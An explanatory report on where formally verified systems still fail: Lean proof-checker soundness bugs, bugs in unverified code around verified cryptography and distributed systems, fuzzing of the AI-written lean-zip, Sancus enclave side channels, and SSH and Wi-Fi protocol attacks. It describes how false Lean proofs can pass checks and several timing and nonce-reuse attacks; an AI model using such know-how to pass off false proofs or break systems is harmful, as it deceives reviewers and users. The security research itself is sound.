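Lean users can bypass part of this protection with the tactic `native_decide`, which is useful for calculations that would take the kernel too long. It compiles the calculation, runs it and adds the answer to the proof as an axiom, a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Its users therefore trust Lean's compiler and the compiled versions of its library functions.

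In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which exploited a mismatch between the logical definition of a Lean function and its compiled version. The function extracts part of a string. For a one-byte slice at an extremely high position, the logical definition returns the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. Ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the slice was empty, while `native_decide` supplied an axiom that the same slice contained text. From that contradiction, Lean can prove any statement.

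The fault was in the compiled string function. Lean's kernel correctly checked a proof that included a false axiom, and Trail of Bits says this was not a kernel bug. Anyone able to submit a Lean proof could have used the fault to deceive a reader who checked only that Lean accepted the proof. A reader who had Lean list the proof's axioms would have seen the extra one.

Trail of Bits reported no tests with independent checkers. A second kernel might not have helped, since it could also accept the axiom. Lean's comparator, a tool for checking untrusted proofs, would reject the proof unless the user had permitted that axiom. According to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a software directory, comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, confirms that it proves the intended statement, compares its axioms with a permitted list and checks it with the kernel again.

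The Lean team merged a fix for the function's memory-safety problem about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch five days later. All stable versions up to 4.33.1 had the flaw. Similar problems had appeared before. In a forum discussion with cmlsharp (2025), Eric Wieser described `native_decide` as "well-known to have soundness bugs". Pîrlea (2025) had reported that Lean's new compiler could change a function's behavior depending on whether it had also compiled a similar function.

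### False proofs that passed Lean's kernel

Two months before the Trail of Bits article, Lean's kernel itself had accepted a false proof that used no suspicious axioms. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained the cause in a postmortem quoted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

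Lean lets users define a data type that refers to itself inside another type. To process such a definition, the kernel creates a simplified auxiliary type. During this step, the kernel dropped parameters that played no part in the data without first checking them. An attacker could hide an invalid expression in such a parameter and use it to prove a falsehood.

Lean's normal front end would have rejected the expression, so the attacker needs a metaprogram, code that runs inside Lean and can send definitions straight to the kernel. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, notes that the victim must build or check a malicious project, which could arrive as a dependency of a legitimate one. Brossard used the flaw to prove 0 = 1 with no axioms.

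Comparator did not stop this attack, according to the release notes for *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* in the Lean Language Reference. Kumar's proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. That version checked the parameter that Lean's kernel had missed, but it had a separate bug in how it checked expressions that extract a field from a structure, and the hidden expression exploited that bug. The current version of nanoda rejected such proofs. Another checker, lean4lean, shared the flaw in Lean's kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design.

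Independent checkers thus helped only to the extent that their code was really different and up to date. They worked well in another case, Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*. It contains a false proof that official kernels up to version 4.33.0 accepted because two different expressions had the same hash, a short number used for quick comparison. Both nanoda and lean4lean reject it.

The notes for *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* list several more kernel fixes, including one for another flaw that could affect people who used comparator without an external checker. AI seems to be speeding up these discoveries. Patrick Hulin found a kernel bug in July with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Trail of Bits used GPT-5.6 when it found the string flaw. De Moura, quoted by Brossard, expects more because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

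Most of these flaws matter far more to people who accept proofs from strangers than to people who write their own. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes an honest author, who may make mistakes, from a malicious one who looks for bugs to exploit. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that Isabelle, the proof assistant behind seL4, has had soundness bugs too. An honest team would have to hit such a bug by accident, and in exactly the way that made a false theorem provable. Someone who accepts proofs from strangers may face deliberate exploits, and so needs to check the axioms, isolate the build and run more than one current kernel.

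## Unverified code around a verified core

A sound proof checker and a correct compiler protect only verified code. That code has to read files and network packets, get memory from the operating system, and pass its results to other programs. Developers rarely verify everything that does this work, so every deployed system has a verification boundary.

### How a call can break a proof's conditions

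A theorem about a function f typically has the form

for all x: if pre(x), then post(x, f(x))

Here pre is a condition on the input, such as a buffer being long enough, and post is what the proof guarantees about the result when pre holds. Only a verified caller has to prove that its input meets pre. If an unverified caller passes input that doesn't, as in the overflow example from hax, the theorem guarantees nothing about the result.

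Verified code also depends on unverified code, so the proof has to assume how the unverified code behaves. For example, seL4's proofs make such assumptions about drivers that control DMA devices.

The surrounding code can also mishandle a correct result. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) describes a case in libcrux-psq, another of Cryspen's libraries. Its verified decryption function returned an error if someone had tampered with a message. The unverified wrapper used `unwrap`, a Rust operation that stops the program on any error, so one malformed message could crash the process. The correct error handling was commented out on the next line.

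### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of its data on several servers so that it can survive the failure of one. The servers follow a protocol to keep the copies consistent, and programmers often make mistakes when implementing these protocols. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with verified protocol code. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications, running tests that duplicated packets and interrupted disk writes, and checking whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

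Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Five involved communication, three disk operations and three resource limits. Nine of the eleven made servers crash or hang.

One bug in Verdi let a client inject commands. The server used spaces and newlines to separate commands, but the code that encoded requests did not escape those characters in the client's data. A client could ask for a key whose name contained a newline and a second command, and the server would run both commands. It then sent two replies where the client expected one, so every later request received the reply meant for the one before. The verified code still made all the servers run the same commands in the same order, as it was meant to.

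Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could make a server apply an old update on top of a newer one, violating the consistency property the developers had proved. They replied, correctly, that the property holds whenever communication behaves as their model requires, but the code they shipped did not meet that requirement.

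Another Verdi crash came from a function that a tool had generated from verified Coq code. The function called itself once for every log entry that a recovering server had missed. If that server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the function overflowed the stack and crashed the lead server. The recovering server could then crash the others one by one. Fonseca and colleagues count this as a shim-layer bug because the proof did not cover memory use, but the code that failed was a faithful translation of the verified function.

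Two bugs were in specifications. The first was that IronFleet's specification did not require it to discard duplicate requests, although the implementation did so. The researchers disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers said they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug. The second was a test in a Chapar client program that could never fail because it checked the wrong variable.

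The remaining three bugs were in verification tools. IronFleet's build tool looked for the line in the verifier's output that reported the number of errors, and stopped reading there. If the underlying prover crashed, the crash message came after that line, so the tool reported success even for a program that asserted a falsehood. The prover did crash, because IronFleet's developers had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries.

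The researchers spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the protocol code itself and found none. When they sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems, they found 12 protocol bugs among 555. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. They plausibly explain the difference by noting that a verified component can violate a proved property only if its developers make two matching mistakes, one in the code and another in the specification or verifier that hides the first, whereas one mistake is enough in the shim layer. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim-layer bugs.

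### Thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in two of Cryspen's libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. One of the nine, an inconsistency in byte order between versions of the code for different processors, caused real decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum protocol.

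The most serious of the nine was probably in hpke-rs, which implements HPKE, a standard for encrypting messages to a public key. The sender numbers the messages in a session, and each number determines a nonce, a value that must never repeat under the same key. From the key and the nonce, the cipher produces a string of bits s and encrypts a message m as m ⊕ s. If two messages have the same nonce, they also have the same s, and their ciphertexts satisfy

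c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (m₁ ⊕ s) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ s) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

If two messages are encrypted with the same key and nonce, an eavesdropper who knows one can read the other. With AES-GCM, a repeated nonce also reveals the key that protects messages from forgery.

hpke-rs stored the message number in 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion values. The code checked whether the number had reached 2⁹⁶ − 1, but a 32-bit number never can. In a release build it went back to 0 instead, and the nonces began to repeat. Verifying the cipher would not have prevented this, because the cipher correctly encrypts each message with the nonce it receives, and the calling code has to keep the nonces distinct.

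RustSec (2026), a database of vulnerabilities in Rust software, rates the bug 9.3 out of 10. The consequences justify a high rating, but an attacker would have to wait for 4.3 billion messages in one session, which takes about 50 days at a thousand messages a second. Programs that set up a new session for each message were not at risk. Version 0.6.0 uses a 64-bit number and an addition that reports an overflow instead of wrapping.

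An example of the second kind is the specification of decompression in ML-KEM. To save space, ML-KEM shortens numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits and later expands them again. The standard defines the expansion of y as 3329 × y / 2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round a division is to add half the divisor first and then drop the remainder:

decompress(y) = ⌊(3329 × y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

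Cryspen's specification of decompression added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. Somebody had apparently copied the constant from compression, where it is correct because the divisor is 3,329. For d = 1 and y = 0, the specification gives 1664 / 2 = 832 instead of 0. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) claims that the specification is wrong on every input. This is true for the smaller values of d that ML-KEM uses, but for d = 11 the specification gives the correct result on about 69% of inputs.

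The Rust code used the correct constant, so users got correct results. But the specification computed a different function, so a full proof that the two matched should have failed. F\* raised no error because Cryspen's build settings made it accept that module's proofs without checking them. The mistake showed that nobody had completed the proof.

Another specification left out a step of ML-KEM encryption. One lemma stated that certain 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit. F\* would have rejected it, but the build skipped slow proofs by default, and the lemma was in one of the slow modules.

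The fourth error was in ML-DSA, where the specification of a multiplication computed x × x instead of x × y. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) explains that the developers had hidden this definition from F\*'s solver and given the solver axioms instead, such as that multiplying by zero gives zero. The definition does not satisfy these axioms. Symbolic Software concludes that F\* would accept incorrect code. This seems too strong, because the axioms are correct for real multiplication and the processor does multiply x by y, so a proof that used only the axioms would still hold for the processor.

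The same article reports two mistakes in how libcrux checked ML-DSA signatures. A signature contains a list of numbers, and the verifier must reject it if any of them is too large. For the smallest version of the scheme the limit is 130,994, but libcrux used 262,066. The signature format cannot hold a number above 131,072, so the check never rejected anything. Someone who held a signing key could have made a signature that libcrux accepted and other libraries rejected. The second mistake was a similar missing check on another part of the signature. Cryspen fixed both in March 2026. It had formally verified much of the arithmetic that ML-DSA uses, but not the top-level signing and verification code.

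Kobeissi sorts the findings into five types, which Red Sky Alliance describes in *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*. The table gives an example of each from Cryspen's libraries.

| Failure type | Example |
|---|---|
| Processor-specific code behaves differently from its model | A fallback for a missing Arm instruction produced wrong SHA-3 hashes |
| Code that calls verified functions omits a check or mishandles an error | The wrapper crashed on a malformed message |
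| The specification is consistent but lacks a rule that users need | An outsider could turn one valid ECDSA signature into another |
| Code that combines verified parts contains an ordinary mistake | Ed25519 key generation altered a secret before hashing it, not after |
| The specification or proof is wrong | The decompression specification used the wrong constant |

In March 2026, Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* reported five more bugs in other Cryspen projects. One was in Bertie, an implementation of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. Researchers had used Bertie in verification work, but its client never checked who had issued a server's certificate or which website it was for. An attacker able to intercept a connection could have impersonated any site with a certificate they made themselves.

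### Bhargavan's reply and the dispute

In a February 2026 post responding to the first of these findings, Bhargavan argued that they fitted a familiar pattern, in which bugs turn up in wrappers and platform-specific code but not in large verified components. His main evidence was HACL\*, which Firefox and Linux use. Tools generate its 135,000 lines of C and assembly from 245,000 lines of verified F\*. Another 1,800 lines of C, called stubs, connect this code to each platform.

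In nine years of use, the developers twice found mistakes in HACL\*'s specifications. More often, users found bugs in the stubs, for example in code that handles byte order on machines the developers had not tested. Bhargavan gives no total for the stub bugs, but they are most of the bugs he describes, although the stubs make up little more than 1% of the C and assembly. The two specification mistakes matter more than their number suggests, because the developers had to change the code as well as the proofs. The verified code had correctly implemented the wrong specification, whereas libcrux's code was right despite the errors in its specifications.

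Later findings contradict two of Bhargavan's claims and qualify a third. He wrote that each repository carefully documents what Cryspen has proved. But Symbolic Software found that the status file listed the module with the false lemma as fully verified, while a comment in the module gave its status as "Lax", meaning that F\* had not fully checked it. Bhargavan also wrote that every change must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it, but no script or automated test in the repository ever switched on the slow proofs.

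Bhargavan's third claim was that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software answered the same day by citing the three ML-KEM errors. Bhargavan was right in a narrow sense, since none of the four specification and proof errors made the Rust code compute a wrong result. But a customer would take "verified" to mean that somebody had checked the proofs, and for some of these modules nobody had. flyingpenguin's blog post *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, which sides with Kobeissi, puts the share of ML-KEM deployment code with checked proofs at 58.4%.

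The two companies also fell out over disclosure. Symbolic Software says that it proposed four fixes and that Cryspen closed them, blocked its account, called its conduct irresponsible and then used the fixes without credit. Cryspen's later advisory, which appears in GCVE's *GHSA-g433-pq76-6cmf*, does name Kobeissi as the first to report the repeated nonces. Bhargavan told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories."

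Kobeissi's company sells security reviews, so it gains from showing that other companies' libraries need them. But its specific findings are easy to check against the code and the published standards, and Cryspen fixed several of the problems it reported. The company also found that Cryspen's libcrux passed a set of tests for known mistakes in ML-KEM implementations (Symbolic Software, 2026).

### The comparison with Amazon

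Kobeissi found the same five types of failure in the verified parts of AWS-LC, Amazon's cryptographic library, but thought Amazon managed them better. AWS describes its proofs as covering "portions of AWS libcrypto", and its documentation lists the algorithms and processors they apply to. For example, the AES-GCM proof covers only 256-bit keys and only x86 processors with certain instructions. According to SoS-VO's *Formal Verification of AWS-LibCrypto*, Amazon runs the proofs automatically on every proposed change to the library.

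Amazon's advantage over Cryspen was that users could find out what it had proved. Its proofs are not necessarily stronger. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* reports that the proofs for AES-256-GCM and SHA-384 cover only certain fixed input sizes, chosen to exercise every branch. Cryspen was aiming for proofs that cover inputs of any size.

AWS-LC has also had bugs near the boundary of its verified code. Joshua Rogers used an AI tool from the security company AISLE to search AWS-LC and s2n-tls, Amazon's TLS library. His *Using AISLE to Find Vulnerabilities in Amazon's Crypto Stack* reports 13 bugs, eight of them in AWS-LC. One function was supposed to validate the certificate of every signer of a document, but it validated only the last signer's. Another bug made HKDF, a key-derivation algorithm, divide by zero if a program chose a hash function whose listed output size was 0. Amazon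 says it has verified HKDF, so the proof probably did not cover such hash functions. If so, unverified code passed a verified function an input outside its precondition. Amazon fixed all 13 bugs and said that none had affected its own services.

Verification can also miss errors inside the verified core. The 2026 ICMC talk *Understanding Formal Verification* described integer overflows that the chosen verification method did not catch in mlkem-native, the ML-KEM code in AWS-LC.

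Developers can mark the boundary between verified and unverified code in the source. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes this approach in SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. A label in the Rust source identifies the parts with proofs, which, according to the paper, do not include the interface to C programs.

### Fuzzing lean-zip

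lean-zip is a Lean program that compresses and decompresses files. AI agents wrote both the program and its proofs. One of its main theorems covers all data smaller than a gigabyte:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

The theorem applies only to files that lean-zip itself has compressed, but an attacker would supply a file made some other way.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the program in April 2026. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation, so that nothing would reveal that the code was verified, and gave it to an AI agent, Claude. The agent used fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and tried 105,823,818 inputs, along with 48 files modelled on known attacks against similar software.

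It found no memory errors in the proved code, but it found two bugs elsewhere, either of which a 156-byte ZIP file could trigger. A ZIP file records the size of the data it contains, and lean-zip's archive parser used this number without comparing it to the size of the file. If the number was a few exabytes, the program tried to reserve that much memory and crashed.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If the file gives its size as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum no longer fits into 64 bits and wraps around:

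(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 ≡ 23 (mod 2⁶⁴)

The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and then copied in data from the file past that limit, overwriting whatever came next in memory. The flaw was in every version of Lean 4 released up to then, so it was not limited to lean-zip. A size check in the parser would have prevented both attacks through ZIP files, but nobody had proved anything about the parser. This gap was easy to overlook, and the experimenter's description of the set-up includes ZIP handling in the "verified code".

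The absence of memory errors in the proved code is weaker evidence for the proofs than it first appears, because Lean's type system already rules out most such errors, even in programs with no theorems. A fuzzer that looks for crashes would also not detect a file decompressed to the wrong contents.

### Where the bugs fell

| Case | Surrounding code | Specifications and proofs | Tools and runtime |
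|---|---|---|---|
| Three distributed systems | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 9 | 4 | None reported |
| HACL\* | More than 2, total not given | 2 | None reported |
| lean-zip | 1 | None reported | 1 |

No one found verified code that violated its own specification in any of these cases. As with seL4's clean record, this is partly a matter of definition, because any failure is attributed to the specification or an assumption. It is more informative that so few specification errors led to wrong code. HACL\*'s developers had to correct verified code twice in nine years, and none of the four errors in libcrux's specifications and proofs affected its results.

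The counts also depend on where people looked. Kobeissi's method for auditing a library starts by identifying the modules that the proofs don't cover, so it tends to find bugs there. HACL\*'s record relies on users, who are more likely to notice a failure on an unusual machine than a subtle error in a specification. Fonseca and colleagues provide the best evidence that verified code has fewer bugs, because they searched it for months and found no protocol errors. But they studied only three systems, all research prototypes.

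The surrounding code is usually small, so concentrating on it makes sense even if the counts exaggerate its share of the bugs. In the distributed systems, the components at the boundary typically came to a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolset that tests only those components and detects 13 of the 16 bugs. But they designed it after finding the bugs, so the figure does not measure how well it would find new ones.

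## Attacker abilities missing from the model

Even when a proof covers all of a system's code, a real attacker may be able to do things that the attacker in the model cannot. The best-documented case is Sancus, a research processor whose designers in 2020 published a proof that a new feature gave attackers no advantage. Over the next four years, researchers found places where the hardware differed from the model, attacker abilities that the model left out, and then an error in the theorem itself.

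### Interrupts and the 2020 proof

Sancus adds enclaves to the MSP430, a 16-bit microprocessor for small devices. An enclave is a block of code and data that no other software, including the operating system, can read or change. Other software can enter the enclave's code only at its first address. The attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including a timer that counts processor cycles.

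The original Sancus disabled interrupts while an enclave ran, so an enclave stuck in an infinite loop could freeze the whole device. Allowing interrupts avoids this but opens a side channel, which Van Bulck and colleagues demonstrated in 2018 with the Nemesis attack. A processor finishes its current instruction before it responds to an interrupt, so the delay reveals how long that instruction takes.

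Busi, Noorman and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Secure Isolation for Interruptible Enclaved Execution on Small Microprocessors*, illustrate this with an enclave that checks a password. The check takes 18 cycles if the password is right and 16 if it is wrong. A careful programmer adds two one-cycle instructions that do nothing, so that both cases take 18. But the instructions after the branch still have different lengths:

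- right password: 4, 1
- wrong password: 1, 1, 2, 1

An interrupt that arrives in the first cycle after the branch waits three more cycles if the password is right and none if it is wrong.

The new design, Sancus_V, hides this by adding a delay so that the interrupt handler always starts after the same number of cycles. It adds a second delay when the enclave resumes. For any two enclaves M₀ and M₁, the designers set out to prove that

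M₀ ≈ M₁ without interrupts if and only if M₀ ≈ M₁ with interrupts

where ≈ means that no attacker can tell the two enclaves apart. This property is called full abstraction. It doesn't guarantee that an enclave keeps its secrets, since the unbalanced password check leaks with or without interrupts. It means that a programmer who has made an enclave safe against attackers without interrupts doesn't have to think about interrupts at all.

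The proof shows how to turn any attack that uses interrupts into one that works without them. The designers wrote it on paper instead of in a proof assistant, and Van Bulck (2024), in *Beyond the Surface*, says the definitions of the two models alone take up about 35 pages. The model contains one enclave, a subset of the processor's instructions, and one input/output device. The device can exchange data with the processor and raise interrupts, but it cannot access memory on its own.

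### Mismatches between the processor and the model

Two of Sancus_V's designers, Jo Van Bulck and Frank Piessens, then helped to attack it. *Mind the Gap* (Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens, 2022) examines Sancus_V and VRASED, a verified design for remote attestation, in which a device computes a keyed checksum of its memory so that someone elsewhere can confirm what software it holds. *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (2018) describes how VRASED combines verified hardware with a checksum routine from HACL\*. VRASED's model lets the attacker control every DMA device, but assumes that the microcontroller follows its specification exactly.

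Bognar and colleagues found attacks on both systems that violated properties their designers had proved. They trace the attacks to mismatches between implementation and model, missing attacker abilities, and errors in deduction. Van Bulck counts more than 16 mismatches and omissions across the two systems, including some that other researchers found later. Busi, Focardi and Luccio (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, list seven mismatches from the 2022 work on Sancus_V:

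| In the model | In the processor |
|---|---|
| Returning from an interrupt does not slow the next instruction | The next instruction takes one extra cycle |
| No instruction takes more than 6 cycles | One takes 7 |
| An interrupted enclave can resume only once | It can resume several times |
| An interrupt handler cannot restart the enclave it interrupted | It can |
| There is one enclave | There can be several |
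| An enclave cannot access unprotected memory | It can |
| An enclave cannot change how interrupts behave | It can |

The first two break the padding, which works only if the designers know exactly how long each instruction takes. The sixth leaks information through a stored value instead of through timing. Suppose one branch of an enclave writes 42 to unprotected memory and then does nothing for a cycle, while the other does nothing for a cycle and then writes 42. Without interrupts, the attacker sees 42 after either branch finishes. With an interrupt one cycle after the branch, the attacker sees 42 if the first branch ran and the old value if the second did. The padding makes the interrupt handler start at the same time in both cases, but it can't hide the difference in memory.

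Bognar and colleagues published patches but warned that these fixed only the flaws they had found. Other researchers had already built designs such as RATA, APEX and PURE on VRASED and used its security arguments in their own arguments, so some of the attacks may also affect these designs.

The developers of an extended version called VRASED+ twice failed to account for an attacker who can measure timing. VRASED+ authenticated requests by comparing a secret-dependent tag with one the sender supplied. It used a standard comparison function that stops at the first wrong byte, so an attacker who times it can find the tag one byte at a time, with at most 256 guesses per byte. The developers replaced the function with one that always examines every byte. Van Dijck, Bognar and Van Bulck found in *Wait a Cycle* that the new function's timing still depends on whether the first wrong byte is too high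 or too low. The attacker can therefore use binary search, which needs about eight guesses per byte.

The same function appears in three later designs with their own security proofs. Van Dijck and colleagues also found that Sancus's cryptographic hardware compares tags 16 bits at a time and stops at the first mismatch. Proofs of authenticity usually assume that an attacker who submits a false tag learns only that the device rejected it. To attack these devices, someone needs only to run untrusted code, which the designs already assume an attacker can do, and read the cycle timer.

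### A side channel through DMA

Bognar and colleagues also described a new side channel through DMA. Sancus stops DMA devices from reading an enclave's memory, but the devices share a memory bus with the processor. If both need the bus at once, one has to wait, so an attacker can measure a device's delays to learn when the enclave is using memory. The attacker in the 2020 model could not do this because the model's only device never accessed memory.

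This attack surprised people because microcontrollers like the MSP430 have no caches and run only one program at a time. Müller, Duque Antón and colleagues (2023), in *MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection*, explain how an attacker can spy on a victim while not running at all:

1. The attacker's program tells a DMA device to make a series of memory accesses and then start a timer.
2. The processor switches to the victim. Whenever the victim and the device use memory at the same moment, the device falls behind, so the timer starts later.
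3. The processor switches back, and the attacker reads the timer.

A designer could add DMA to the model and prove the theorem again, but the model might still omit another device that the attacker can use. Müller and colleagues avoid listing the attacker's devices by analysing the chip's complete hardware design. They compare two copies of the chip in which the victim's accesses to its protected memory differ. Let S be all the stored state outside both the processor core and the victim's memory. A solver checks whether one clock cycle can make any part of S differ between the copies. If a part that the attacker can read later might differ, the chip is vulnerable. If only temporary state differs, such as a buffer that the next transfer overwrites, the method removes that state from S and checks again.

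Eventually it either finds a leak or reaches a set S for which

S equal at time t implies S equal at time t + 1

By induction, S then stays equal forever, so a check that spans two clock cycles covers attacks that last thousands of cycles. On Pulpissimo, an open-source RISC-V chip, the researchers used the method to find a new version of the attack that uses an accelerator and ordinary memory and doesn't need a timer. They then changed the design and proved that the modified design has no leaks of this kind. Their proof applies to chips with a single simple core and assumes that the core keeps no trace of the victim's secrets.

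### What ALVIE found

In 2024, Busi, Focardi and Luccio built a tool called ALVIE to search for mismatches automatically. It runs short programs on a simulation of Sancus's actual hardware design and uses the results to build a small model of what an attacker can observe. For each group of programs, it builds four of these models, one for each combination of two secret values and two attackers, only one of whom can use interrupts. If only the attacker with interrupts can tell the secrets apart, interrupts have created a leak that the 2020 theorem was meant to rule out.

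ALVIE rediscovered six of the seven mismatches in the table. It could not find the seventh because it could not yet create several enclaves. It then found two more in the latest version of the processor, which included all the patches. The processor reset itself after a forbidden memory access, whereas in the model such an access raises an exception, which passes control to a handler that the attacker supplies. An enclave could also reset the processor deliberately, which the model does not allow.

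Both flaws let an attacker who can use interrupts learn which branch an enclave took. Suppose one branch causes a reset immediately and the other causes it one cycle later. An attacker who can't use interrupts sees a reset in both cases and can't tell when it happened. An attacker who times an interrupt correctly sees the interrupt handler run only if the reset came later.

With the settings Busi and colleagues used, the chance that all four of ALVIE's learned models are accurate enough is at least 0.99⁴, or about 96%. If they are, the comparison also has at least a 96% chance of giving the right answer. These figures apply only to the attackers and enclave programs that the user has described. The researchers excluded attacks that depend on missing abilities, so finding no attacks would not have ruled out the DMA channel.

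### The flaw in the theorem

The obvious repair was to make the processor raise exceptions as the model did, which took only a small change to an existing setting. But Busi, Degano and colleagues, in *Exceptions Prove the Rule*, showed in September 2024 that the model handled exceptions wrongly too. Five of them had worked on the original proof. Their counterexample is an enclave that branches on a secret:

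```
      jz   zero
      nop                     ; 1 cycle
      nop                     ; 1 cycle
      mov  r8, &public        ; 4 cycles
zero: mov  &private, &public  ; 6 cycles
```

If the secret is zero, the processor jumps straight to the last line. Otherwise it runs the three instructions in between. Both `mov` instructions try to write to unprotected memory, which the rules forbid, so the enclave always causes an exception. The original model started the exception handler when the offending instruction finished, which is 6 cycles after the jump whether the secret is zero or non-zero (1 + 1 + 4 in the non-zero case). An attacker without interrupts therefore sees the same exception at the same time either way.

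The attacker sets a timer interrupt for the first cycle after the jump. If the secret is non-zero, the processor is running a one-cycle `nop`, which it finishes before starting the interrupt handler. If the secret is zero, the processor is in the middle of the six-cycle `mov`. When the `mov` ends, the exception takes priority over the waiting interrupt, so the exception handler runs instead. The attacker learns whether the secret is zero by seeing which handler runs. The researchers confirmed the attack on the processor's published hardware design.

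To fix the model, they made the exception handler start when the offending instruction begins. The real processor can't easily do this because it detects the violation only while the instruction is running. For hardware, they therefore proposed always starting the handler six cycles after the offending instruction begins, because the longest instruction takes six cycles. The table gives all times in cycles after the jump.

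| | Secret non-zero | Secret zero |
|---|---|---|
| Offending instruction begins | 2 | 0 |
| Handler starts, original rule | 2 + 4 = 6 | 0 + 6 = 6 |
| Handler starts, repaired model | 2 | 0 |
| Handler starts, hardware version | 2 + 6 = 8 | 0 + 6 = 6 |

The repair leaves this enclave's secret exposed and lets an attacker without interrupts discover it too, from the two-cycle difference. This restores the theorem, which guarantees only that interrupts give an attacker no extra power. It also means that a programmer can notice the leak by testing the enclave without interrupts. Busi, Focardi and Luccio had suggested a more protective alternative, in which the processor ignores forbidden accesses where it can, but this would need a new proof.

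This failure was more serious than the earlier ones because the counterexample exists within the model, so the theorem was false. The DMA channel, by contrast, fits Murray and van Oorschot's point that attacks refute claims about real machines rather than proofs. A proof assistant would almost certainly have exposed the error in the theorem, and Busi and colleagues call for machine-checked proofs for this reason. It would not have found the mismatches between the model and the real processor, because a proof assistant cannot examine the processor itself.

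### SSH

Proofs about network protocols have failed in the same way, even though they usually assume the attacker can read, block, change and invent messages. For example, researchers have attacked SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to remote computers, and repaired its proofs more than once.

In *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme*, first published in 2002, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre found a weakness in SSH's encryption and proved that several modified versions were secure. In their model, the receiver takes a complete encrypted packet and returns either a message or an error. But the length of each packet is encrypted, so a real SSH receiver has to decrypt the first block before it knows how much more data to expect.

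Albrecht, Paterson and Watson exploited this in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (2009). The attacker copies an encrypted block from earlier in the connection and sends it as the start of a new packet. The receiver decrypts the block and treats the first 32 bits as a length. The attacker then sends more data a little at a time until the receiver reports an error. The amount of data accepted reveals the length, which lets the attacker work out 32 bits of the original message. Against OpenSSH, the most widely used implementation, an attempt succeeded only about once in 262,000 tries, and each failure ended the connection. The attack also applied to one of the versions that had a proof.

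The model left out an attacker's ability to deliver a packet in pieces and watch how the receiver reacts. Paterson and Watson added this ability in 2010 and proved that SSH is secure when it uses counter mode, a different way of encrypting. In 2016, Albrecht and colleagues extended this kind of proof to newer encryption methods in OpenSSH, including ChaCha20-Poly1305.

The Terrapin attack, which Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk published in 2023, broke the integrity of connections that used ChaCha20-Poly1305. Each side of an SSH connection counts the packets it sends and receives, and uses these counts to detect missing packets. The counts start before encryption does, and SSH did not reset them when encryption began. Suppose the server has sent n packets and the client has received n:

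1. During the unencrypted handshake, the attacker sends the client an extra message that SSH tells it to ignore. The client's count rises to n + 1.
2. Once encryption is on, the attacker deletes the server's first encrypted packet. The server's count also rises to n + 1.
3. The counts match again, so neither side notices the missing packet.

The attacker can't read the SSH connection, but can turn off some of SSH's newer protections by removing a message that negotiates optional features. Bäumer and colleagues found that 71.6% of SSH servers on the internet supported a vulnerable encryption method.

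The 2016 proofs covered only the encrypted channel and assumed that the packet counts matched at the start and that the attacker could not interfere with the handshake. SSH's developers responded by adding an option called strict key exchange, which resets the counts when encryption begins and rejects unexpected messages during the handshake. If both the client and the server support it, the counts match again and the old proofs can apply. The counter-mode method that Paterson and Watson had analysed was not vulnerable to Terrapin, because deleting a packet makes the next one decrypt incorrectly.

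### Wi-Fi and TLS

WPA2, which protects most Wi-Fi networks, uses a four-message handshake to agree on a key. In 2005, He, Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the handshake keeps the key secret and that each side can be sure whom it is talking to. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Vanhoef and Piessens showed how to read Wi-Fi traffic without violating either property.

A client installs the key when it receives the third message, then starts numbering its packets. If the client's reply is lost, the access point resends the third message, so an attacker can trigger a resend by blocking the reply. Many clients reinstalled the same key when they received the resent message and restarted the numbering. They therefore reused nonces, with the same consequences as the nonce reuse in hpke-rs.

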